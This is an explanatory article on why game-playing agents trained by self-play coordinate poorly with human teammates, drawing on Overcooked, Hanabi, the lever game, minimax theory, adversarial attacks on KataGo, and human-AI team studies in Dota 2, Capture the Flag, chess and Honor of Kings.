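# Why game-playing AI trained by self-play does poorly with human teammates

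## How are game-playing agents trained, and how is teamwork tested?

In self-play, a game-playing program learns from games against copies of itself. This method helped produce some of the best-known results in machine learning. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), experts had expected grandmaster-level play to take at least ten more years. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached superhuman strength through self-play alone. Self-play was also a large part of the training of agents (programs that choose actions in a game) that beat expert players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

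All of these games are competitive. Researchers have since used self-play to train agents for cooperative games, in which two players earn one shared score. These agents do very well when paired with a copy of themselves, but often do badly when paired with a person. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked whether the techniques behind superhuman opponents can also create a superior teammate. The comparison is between uses of a training method, since researchers trained new agents for the cooperative games rather than reusing AlphaGo. Training a new agent for each game is normal even among competitive games. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used one learning procedure for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but its developers trained a separate instance for each.

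### Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the game, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, which in many games stays at zero until something worth points happens. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen. Training starts with a more or less random policy and gradually shifts it towards actions that led to more reward. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and training adjusts these parameters.

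An agent that only repeated its best action so far would never find a better one. Plaat compares this to a newcomer to a neighbourhood who finds one route to the supermarket and sticks to it, though a shorter one may exist. Training therefore includes some exploration, such as a random action one time in ten. Even so, an agent learns only about situations that come up in its training games, and in a two-player game these depend heavily on the other player's habits.

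In self-play, an agent trains by playing with a copy of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learns this way. Its network starts with random parameters. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search procedure uses these outputs to try out continuations and pick a move. The same network plays both sides. Each game is scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The parameters are then adjusted to bring the forecasts closer to the actual results and the move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and the updated network plays the next games. After 700,000 such updates, with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and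 lost none.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also counts games against past versions of the agent as self-play. Past versions help because an agent that plays only its newest version can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy loses to an earlier one.

In a cooperative game, the training loop is the same, except that both players earn the same reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of simulated cooks this way in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. To speed up learning, they added small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced them to zero during training.

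### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) trains several agents in parallel and tunes their learning settings during training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* as a general tuning method, not as a way to improve teamwork. In any learning procedure, somebody has to choose settings such as how much the parameters change at each update, and a poor choice can ruin a run. In PBT, an agent that lags behind periodically replaces its parameters with those of a better one and continues with slightly altered settings.

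Carroll and colleagues adapted PBT to two-player games. In each round, their program draws pairs of agents from the population, trains each pair together for a number of steps and records the scores. It then replaces the worst agents with copies of the best, alters the copies' settings and starts the next round. Training with partners other than itself might make an agent less dependent on one partner's way of playing. However, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that agents that learn together for a shared reward tend to end up playing alike, and the copying step can only add to that.

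Some papers, including *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), use "PBT" for any training that involves a population. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because training a new agent with a frozen partner pool (a set of finished agents that no longer learn) is a different procedure with different results.

### Opponents, partners and conventions

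Go is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so they have no opponents and their performance is measured only by the size of that reward.

A little notation makes the rest easier to state. Following Zhang, Liang and colleagues, write $S(A, B)$ for the expected return when the agent follows policy $A$ and its partner follows policy $B$:

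$$S(A, B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two players' actions, and $R$ is the reward they share. $S(A, B)$ is the total reward the pair earns in a game, averaged over many games. Self-play in a common-payoff game looks for the policy $A$ that maximizes $S(A, A)$. The best response to a partner $B$ is the policy $A$ that maximizes $S(A, B)$, and the best response to a set of partners maximizes the average of $S(A, B)$ across the set. A policy that maximizes $S(A, A)$ can still score poorly with other partners.

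This can happen because cooperative games are full of conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partners all choose it. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two agents who meet face to face and need to get past each other. Passing on either side works equally well, but the agents may collide if they haven't settled on which side to use.

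### The two test games

Most of the experiments use one of two games. The first is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built. Zhang, Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that have since used Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup they deliver earns the team 20 points. At every time step, each cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. In the original experiments a game lasted 400 steps, so a score of 200 means the team delivered ten soups.

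The cooking itself is easy. The difficulty comes from the kitchens, of which there are five standard ones:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter, so each has a job that suits it.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and the cooks have to circulate without blocking each other.
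- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a dish alone.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a counter, where passing onions across the counter beats carrying them round.

Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for each kitchen. Later studies changed some details, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. For instance, Strouse and colleagues used tomato soup and games of 540 steps.

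The second game is Hanabi, a card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's cards but not their own.

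On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or tries to play a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it, which uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. If a player tries to play a card that does not fit on any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The final score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, but it drops to zero if the team loses all three lives. Some earlier research instead counted the cards played up to that point. With the official scoring, an average of 12 can come from a pair that reliably plays twelve cards or from a pair that scores 24 in half its games and loses all its lives in the other half.

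The rules allow no other talk, and there are too few tokens to reveal everything. Bard and colleagues calculate that two players can give at most 29 hints in a game, using the 8 tokens they start with, up to 17 regained from discards and 4 from completed stacks. That is not enough to reveal both colour and number for all 25 cards the team needs. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. A player told only that a certain card is red may conclude that it is safe to play, since the partner would otherwise have had little reason to mention it. This works when both players reason the same way about hints, so Hanabi depends on conventions much more than Overcooked does.

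### Scores with copies, with other agents and with people

Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. Researchers test it by pairing an agent with partners it didn't train with.

When a copy of the agent fills that seat, the result is the self-play score, $S(A, A)$. It measures only how well the agent has learned to play with its training partner.

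Cross-play pairs the agent with partners it did not train with. The cheapest such partners are agents from other runs of the same training method. Each run begins from a different random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in training, such as the network's starting parameters. If $n$ runs produce the policies $A_1, \dots, A_n$, the inter-seed cross-play score is the average over all pairs from different runs:

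$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} S(A_i, A_j)$$

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) arranges the pairings in a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. A wide gap between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score means that each run settled on its own conventions.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy game to show how wide the gap between self-play and cross-play scores can get. Two players each choose one of ten identical levers, and they earn 1 point if they choose the same one. A self-play run soon settles on some lever, so $S(A, A) = 1$, a perfect score. Another run has no reason to settle on the same lever. If every run picks its lever by chance, two runs match one time in ten, so the cross-play score averages 0.1, the same as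 two strangers guessing.

A narrow gap is weaker evidence than it may seem, since two agents that never move have no gap. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues stress in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) that even a high score between agents trained from different seeds is necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers, because all runs of a method might share a convention that no person uses. Runs of one program may also be more alike than agents from separate developers. Wolski and colleagues checked this for Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, in the cooperative card game Yokai. They wrote 22 versions of the training code, ran each with eight seeds and kept the 11 versions that learned to play competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. So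 different seeds were a fair substitute for different developers in this test, which covered one method in one game and involved no people.

The human-play score is $S(A, H)$, where $H$ is a person, averaged over the participants in a study. This score matters most here, but it is also the most expensive to measure and the noisiest, because people differ in skill and get better as they play. Studies also differ in design. Carroll and colleagues paired each of their 60 participants with a single type of agent, while Zhang, Liang and colleagues had each of 73 people play with six types in random order, so that differences in skill between participants would not favor any one type.

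Testing with people is expensive, so many papers use a human proxy, a model that stands in for a person. Researchers usually build one by behaviour cloning. They record games between people, train a model to predict which action a person took in each situation, and use those predictions to choose the model's actions in play. Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings in two and trained one model on each half, so that an agent trained with the first model could be tested with the second. For Hanabi, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built proxies from a large collection of human games and made them available only through a controlled evaluation system, so that nobody could train agents with the proxies used for testing. Proxies are cheap and give repeatable results. But unlike a person, a cloned model of the kind Carroll and colleagues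 used does not learn from its partner during a game, so an agent that is hard to play with can do worse with the model than it would with people.

Neither kind of score can be compared directly with self-play scores, because a slow or inexperienced partner delivers fewer soups however well the agent cooperates. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested Overcooked agents with both proxies and people, reports generally lower scores with humans than between AI agents and attributes this to the participants' uneven experience of the game. A drop from $S(A, A)$ to $S(A, H)$ therefore combines the effects of bad coordination and a weaker player. Carroll and colleagues separated these effects by training an extra agent directly with the test proxy to estimate how many points a pair with that partner could earn. No such agent is available for real people, so the fairest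 comparison is between different agents playing with the same people or with groups drawn from the same pool.

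## Why does self-play work against opponents but not with partners?

A self-play agent meeting a person for the first time faces a player unlike any it trained with. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, so Carroll and colleagues asked why this change had not defeated the programs that beat experts at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. They hypothesized that unexpected human behavior hurts an agent's performance in cooperative games but not in competitive ones. The claim about competitive games rests on a classic result in game theory.

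### The minimax guarantee

Take a two-player zero-sum game, and write $u(A, B)$ for the first player's average payoff when the first player follows policy $A$ and the second follows policy $B$. The second player's payoff is $-u(A, B)$. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that if the game is finite and the players may randomize, then

$$\max_A \min_B u(A, B) = \min_B \max_A u(A, B) = v$$

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the second responds with the policy that minimizes the first player's average payoff. On the right, the second player commits first. Both orders give the same number $v$, the value of the game. A policy that reaches the maximum on the left is a minimax policy, and it earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent. When both players use minimax policies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by changing only its own policy.

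In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax policy is to play each option a third of the time, and the value is zero. Nobody can beat this policy on average. It also averages zero against somebody who always plays rock, so it doesn't exploit bad play. An opponent's mistake can never push a minimax player's average result below $v$, but it won't always raise it.

Equilibrium policies are also interchangeable. Suppose one training run ends at the equilibrium $(A_1, B_1)$ and another at $(A_2, B_2)$. If $A_1$ then plays against $B_2$, $A_1$ earns at least $v$ and $B_2$ concedes at most $v$, because both are minimax policies. The result is exactly $v$, even though the two runs were not coordinated.

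If self-play reaches a point where the policy is a best response to its own copy, the policy and the copy form an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, this equilibrium guarantees the agent a minimum expected score against any opponent. Self-play can also end at an equilibrium in a common-payoff game, but there it guarantees the score only when the partner is the copy.

### Two game trees

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small games. In each, the agent moves left or right and then the human moves left or right.

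In the competitive game, the human wants to minimize the agent's reward. The agent goes right because the human's best reply there leaves it with 3, whereas going left would let the human hold it to less. If the human makes a mistake after the agent goes right, the agent gets 7.

In the cooperative game, the best shared reward is 8, which requires the agent to go left and the human to respond by going right. The agent goes left, but the human mistakenly goes left too, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

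The competitive agent planned for the worst reply, so an unexpected reply could only help it, whereas the cooperative agent planned for the best reply, so an unexpected one could only hurt it. Making the cooperative agent more cautious would not necessarily fix this. Suppose, to change the example slightly, that going right were certain to earn 5. If the human errs with probability $p$, going left earns $8 - 7p$ on average, which is better than 5 as long as $p$ is below 3/7. The agent therefore needs to know roughly how often its partner makes mistakes, and playing with a copy of itself leads it to a wrong estimate.

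### The lever game

An AI trained by self-play can do poorly even with a highly skilled partner, so human error, which the second tree illustrates, is only part of the problem. A variant of the lever game, also from Hu and colleagues, shows this. Matching on any of nine levers still earns 1 point, but matching on the tenth earns only 0.9.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both picked the lever that pays 0.9, they would earn that amount every time. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained with the researchers' method, Other-Play, scored 0.9 in both settings.

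Each self-play agent plays this game perfectly with its own copy. A training run that ended on the odd lever would look less successful, since it would score 0.9 instead of 1. More training only reinforces the agent's arbitrary choice.

Game theorists call this a problem of equilibrium selection. Both players choosing the same lever is an equilibrium, so the lever game has at least ten equilibria, and unlike those of a zero-sum game, they are not interchangeable. If one player chooses lever three and the other chooses lever seven, they score nothing. Chirra and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as the problem of getting strangers to select compatible equilibria independently, and self-play gives them no way to do so. The same pattern appears in much larger games. For one kitchen in Overcooked V2, a newer and harder version of the cooking test, Chirra and colleagues cite an average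 of 172 points for self-play agents paired with their own copies and 36 for those paired with agents from other runs.

The odd lever is a sensible choice because it is the only one that two strangers can single out. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains that the nine equal levers are symmetric, so without shared labels a player can do no better than pick among them at random. But choosing the odd lever only works if the partner reasons similarly. If the partner picks the odd lever with probability $q$ and otherwise chooses at random among the rest, picking the odd lever earns $0.9q$ on average and picking one of the others earns $(1-q)/9$. The odd lever is therefore better once $q$ passes about 11%. With a partner who chooses at random among all ten, it is slightly worse (0.09 against 0.10).

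People usually share more context than this. Hu and colleagues mention the well-known puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. The friends' shared culture makes some places stand out. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave such context out of their own setting, so an agent that coordinates well with other agents there could still miss the choice that seems obvious to a person.

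Cooperative games do have policies with a guaranteed minimum score, but the minimum is usually too low to be useful. In the lever game, a player who picks the odd lever 11% of the time and each of the others just under 10% will average about 0.099 points whatever the partner does. That guarantee holds even if the partner is trying to miss, which a teammate has little reason to do, and securing it means giving up nearly all the points the pair could have earned.

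### Three causes of failure

At least three different things can go wrong when a self-play agent plays with a person, and they call for different remedies.

One reason is that an agent trained with a copy of itself acts as if its partner will play optimally, because its policy is a good response to what the copy would do. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Overcooked. The person is standing near a finished soup and the plates, while the agent is facing a pot that still needs an onion. The quickest plan is for the person to turn round and add the onion while the agent plates and delivers the soup, but the person is clearly about to pick up a plate. An agent that treats the person as optimal heads for the plates anyway, and nobody fills the pot. An accurate model of how people play would prevent this.

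Arbitrary conventions cause trouble even between two flawless players, as with the levers. Making the agent or its partner more skilful doesn't help here. The agent needs some way to find out or work out which convention its partner uses.

The last cause is that the agent meets states it never saw in training, where its behaviour is largely a matter of luck. For example, if the agent's copy never leaves a plate in the middle of the counter, the agent may stand still or walk back and forth when a person does, even though the right response is obvious and doesn't depend on a convention. Carroll and colleagues thought unfamiliar states were unlikely to explain their results, though they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost score.

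In a real game, these causes usually occur together. If an agent has learned through self-play to walk clockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen, a person who walks the other way is both following a different convention and creating head-on meetings that the agent never saw in training. An observer can't tell from the collision which matters more. The small games separate the causes. The lever game consists of a single decision that looks the same to every player, so it contains no unfamiliar states, and training on more situations could not help. In the cooperative game tree, there is only one best plan and the agent knows it, so the failure comes entirely from the agent's expectation that the human will follow that plan.

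Unlike the other two causes, unfamiliar states can also hurt an agent in a competitive game. The minimax guarantee holds for a policy that responds well in every state an opponent can bring about, including states that never arise when the agent plays a copy of itself. In Go, self-play has not produced such a policy.

### What the attacks on KataGo change

KataGo is a Go program that learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo in games against a frozen copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

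Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search. The researchers patched this weakness by hand and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

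The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts can also learn the adversary's strategy and use it against KataGo without a computer.

The distance from a minimax policy has a name, exploitability:

$$\text{exploitability}(A) = v - \min_B u(A, B)$$

Exploitability is how far below the value of the game the most damaging opponent can push a policy. Nobody can compute it exactly for Go, but any successful adversary gives a lower bound. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is zero. A program that loses 97% of its games to some opponent then averages −0.94, so its exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, as Wang and colleagues point out, but a state-of-the-art program trained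 by actual self-play had ended up almost as far from one as possible.

So the minimax argument can't fully explain why self-play agents beat people, because it describes a policy these agents don't have.

Most unfamiliar positions in an ordinary game arise because the human played a weaker move, and a strong program usually plays well enough from there to win. It took an opponent trained against KataGo, or a person who had learned the trick, to beat it. But a cooperative agent can do badly with a well-meaning partner who is just slow or passes on the other side. The contrast Carroll and colleagues drew therefore holds for the opponents an agent is likely to meet, but not for every possible opponent.

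Defences against the attack have had partial success. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of its training games (at first 0.08%) from positions based on the ring attack. This worked against the original adversary. According to the project's results page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network from May 2023 beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search. New adversaries were another matter. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained the attacker against newer networks and tested two further defences:

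- Against KataGo's December 2023 network, a retrained ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 search steps per move and, as *Beyond the Board* reports, 27% at 65,536. Another version won 56% against the stronger May 2024 network at the higher setting.
- The researchers then alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.
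- They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained ring attack won 78% at 65,536 steps.

One adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort, but that none of their defences withstood a freshly trained attacker. Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, they see self-play as a likely cause. An agent that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may have little reason to explore, and can settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails badly on rings.

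Other network designs may still reduce the damage. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from about 70% to 24% on a set of recorded games. KataGo has since gained a transformer-based design. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, its analysis is significantly stronger and it misreads complicated fights less often. But greater strength in ordinary games is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because KataGo was already strong when it lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's adaptation of a conversation on the podcast All Things Go, KataGo's creator says Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things.

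## How did agents for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft do with human teammates?

A few of the programs that beat experts have also played with human teammates. These cases involve the competitive agents themselves, whereas researchers trained new agents for Overcooked and Hanabi. Most were exhibitions, and among the famous systems, only DeepMind's agents for the game Capture the Flag were carefully tested with human teammates.

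Each of these games has two sides. If copies of one agent fill a whole team, the team acts like a single player in a zero-sum game, so the minimax argument applies at least in that case. Once a person replaces one of the copies, the team combines policies that were not trained together.

### AlphaGo and AlphaStar

In May 2017, at a summit in Wuzhen, China, AlphaGo partnered two Chinese professionals in an exhibition of Pair Go. Gu Li and AlphaGo played black against Lian Xiao and AlphaGo, and on each side the person and the program took turns to place a stone (CGTN, *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?*). This version of AlphaGo had learned from the games of earlier versions (Okun, 2017, *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*). Lian Xiao's pair won by resignation, according to the Go server Pandanet.

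That result doesn't show how good a partner AlphaGo was, because both pairs included AlphaGo and one of them had to win. Testing that would have required many games in which the mixed pair faced two professionals or AlphaGo alone. The participants enjoyed the game. Gu Li said such games would give players new ideas, and AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, compared the game to four painters sharing a canvas, according to the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017). A longer series was unlikely, since Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) announced that the summit was AlphaGo's last match event.

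There is even less evidence for StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games, then trained in a league, a growing collection of agents that included past versions and agents trained to find the others' weaknesses. This gave it much more varied opponents than plain self-play would have, but no teammates. DeepMind tested it in one-against-one matches, so its results don't show how it would do with a human ally, and it may never have played with one. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, count it among the systems whose developers focused on competing with people.

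### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a team game, so OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019, is more informative. Each of the five players on a team controls one character, called a hero, and tries to help destroy the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes almost pure self-play. The program played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team, working from nearly identical information. Because OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, one would expect it to be a poor partner for a person.

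OpenAI had considered a cooperative match at the 2018 Dota 2 world championship but assumed that playing with humans would require dedicated training. In April 2019 it tried one anyway. Four well-known figures from the Dota scene played two against two, each pair with three copies of OpenAI Five. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it was very surprised by how well this worked, though it called the skill only a "rudimentary ability to be a teammate". Its testers felt supported by the bots, learned from them and generally had fun.

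One of the four, Sheever, recalled that a bot had given its life for her. She said it had tried to help as if sure she knew what she was doing, when she obviously didn't. She liked this and said she didn't often get such trust from human teammates. But her story also fits an agent that plays as if its partner were as good as a copy of itself, the same assumption that leaves a pot unfilled in Overcooked, and one anecdote can't settle what the network was responding to.

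For four days afterwards, anyone could play with or against OpenAI Five online. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* gives 18,689 participants for the cooperative mode and 15,019 for the competitive one. The event's well-known 99.4% win rate, over 7,257 games, is for games against human teams. OpenAI's announcement gives only impressions of cooperative play, with no win rate for mixed teams and no comparison with other teammates. The showcase match couldn't provide that comparison, because OpenAI Five was again on both sides.

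So a self-play agent can be a tolerable teammate for strangers in a game as complicated as Dota 2. Varied training may have helped, since Berner and colleagues randomized the heroes and the items they bought to prepare the program for unfamiliar human strategies. The exhibition gives no way to estimate how many games a mixed team loses through poor coordination.

### Capture the Flag

DeepMind's work on the shooting game *Quake III Arena* looks like the best counterexample to the claim that agents trained to win make poor partners. DeepMind's agents played Capture the Flag, in which each team tries to steal the flag from the other team's base and carry it home. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

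In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together in two-against-two games. For each game, their program picked one agent at random and three others, favouring those of similar skill, then split the four into teams at random. The maps also varied. Each agent played about 450,000 games and therefore had to win with whatever teammate it got.

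The researchers also used population-based training, in which weaker agents copied stronger ones. Each agent had its own reward weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or seeing a teammate capture one. Weaker agents copied these weights too, which favoured those that led to wins.

In Capture the Flag, plain self-play did much worse than training with a population. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, and one with hand-set rewards for game events stayed below the level of strong human players. Training with a population succeeded, though Jaderberg and colleagues found it hard to keep the population diverse.

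Forty people with experience of such games then played in a tournament. After two warm-up games against scripted bots, each played seven games in randomly drawn teams, with and against both people and agents. They weren't told which players were agents, and nobody was allowed to communicate. Teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. The only people who beat two agents had an agent as their teammate, and these mixed pairs won about 5% of their games against two agents.

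*Capture the Flag*, a later DeepMind account by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), reports that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* adds that pairs of one human and one agent captured more flags on average than pairs of humans, and that most of the teammates people preferred were agents.

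Because the players didn't know who was human, prejudice for or against machines can't easily explain the ratings. The ban on talking matters more, because the human pairs were strangers. People normally coordinate by talking, as the AI researcher Mark Riedl pointed out when he doubted that the agents really collaborate as people do. In a separate study, two professional game testers who could talk freely practised against a pair of agents. After six hours on one fixed map, they were winning consistently by charting the routes the agents usually took and timing their own runs to avoid them. On newly generated maps, they won only 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice.

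### Skill or teamwork?

Carroll and colleagues agreed that mixed teams did well in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, but said the advantage may come from the AI's individual ability and not from coordination with people. They didn't test this.

The Capture the Flag agents had better individual aim and reactions than people. They hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, against 48% for people, and tried to tag a newly visible opponent after about 258 milliseconds, against 559. Neither advantage fully explains their wins. When DeepMind cut the agents' accuracy to roughly the human level, they still won more often than people did. DeepMind also trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players beat these only 21% of the time. But finding a way through an unfamiliar maze and judging when to run for the flag are also individual skills.

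The rating system used in the study makes it possible to work out how far individual skill alone would go. Jaderberg and colleagues adapted Elo ratings from chess by assuming that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If the two teams' totals are $R_1$ and $R_2$, then

$$P(\text{team 1 wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_1 - R_2)/400}}$$

This formula has no term for how well two players work together. Suppose an agent is rated $d$ points above a person. A pair made up of one agent and one person is then $d$ points behind two agents and $d$ points ahead of two people. If this mixed pair has a 5% chance of beating two agents, $d$ is about 510. With that gap, the mixed pair should beat two people in 95% of games, and two people should beat two agents in about 0.3%.

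A model without any teamwork predicts that mixed pairs will beat human pairs, and that people will rarely beat two agents without an agent on their own team. The agents may still have been good partners, but the tournament can't show it, because adding one very strong player to a team would have produced the same pattern. To tell whether teamwork or individual strength explains the results, researchers would need to pair the same weaker player with different partners whose individual strength is known.

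### Chess engines with a weak partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly the same experiment in chess. The strong player was Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero and trained by self-play. The weak player was Maia, a network that imitates human moves at a chosen level, here the level of online players who are stronger than only about a fifth of the others. Each team had one strong and one weak player, who could not consult each other, and a coin flip before every move decided which of them made it. This is close to Pair Go, except that neither partner knows who will move next.

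They built three alternatives to Leela:

- Tree uses Maia's own network to search ahead, so it considers the continuations Maia would find plausible.
- Expector takes a few candidate moves, simulates the next two moves for every combination of strong and weak players who might make them, and picks the candidate with the best average chance of winning.
- Attuned is Leela after further training on 10,000 of these tag-team games.

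In the scores below, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. In the team games, both sides had the same version of Maia as the weak partner.

| Strong player's seat | Alone against Leela | In a team against Leela's team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | 0.5% | 56.5% |
| Expector | 14.0% | 66.5% |
| Attuned | 12.5% | 55.0% |
| A second Maia | 0% | 7.5% |

Leela's team lost three of its four match-ups to players that Leela easily beats in ordinary chess, so team strength is not the sum of individual skill. Tree almost never even draws against Leela on its own, but it beat Leela when both had Maia as a partner. A team of two Maias lost heavily, so being similar to the partner isn't enough either.

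Expector's own moves lost 0.21 percentage points more winning probability per move than Leela's, but its Maia partner lost 0.84 points less per move than Leela's Maia partner. Some of this gap came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, which isn't cooperation. To see how much, Hamade and colleagues built one version of Expector that could only set traps and another that could only help its partner. The trapping version scored 62.5% against Leela's team, and the helping version scored 57%. Helping alone was enough to beat a stronger player, though trapping was more effective. In a game with no opposing team, Expector could only help its partner.

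The skill also depends on the partner. Expector's team scored only 44% when paired with a weakened version of the chess program Stockfish, which plays about as well as Maia but in a very different style. With models of 23 individual human players, its median score was 53.3%. All of these partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with people to later work.

### Honor of Kings

Tests with human teammates come from *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game much like Dota 2, with two teams of five. For a 2023 study, Gao and colleagues recruited 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. These players joined teams of agents as strong as Wukong, one of the best programs for the game, and played against five such agents. A team of five agents would win half its games against an identical team. The win rate was 42% with one top player on the team, 26% with two and 8% with three.

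These drops partly reflect individual skill, since the agents are better players than the people who replaced them. A more useful comparison is with another agent in the same study, which played about as well but could exchange plans with its human teammates. People in this game already send signals by dragging a button to a place on the map. The researchers' program turned each signal into a command with a location, a task and a time limit of 20 seconds, and the agents sent commands in the same form. Another network estimated each command's value, and the agent carried out the one with the highest estimate. During the test, agents could exchange commands with people but not with each other. A third type of agent picked a command at random.

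| Agents in the team | One top-30% player | One top-1% player | Two top-1% players | Three top-1% players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No communication | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Random choice of command | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Choice by estimated value | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

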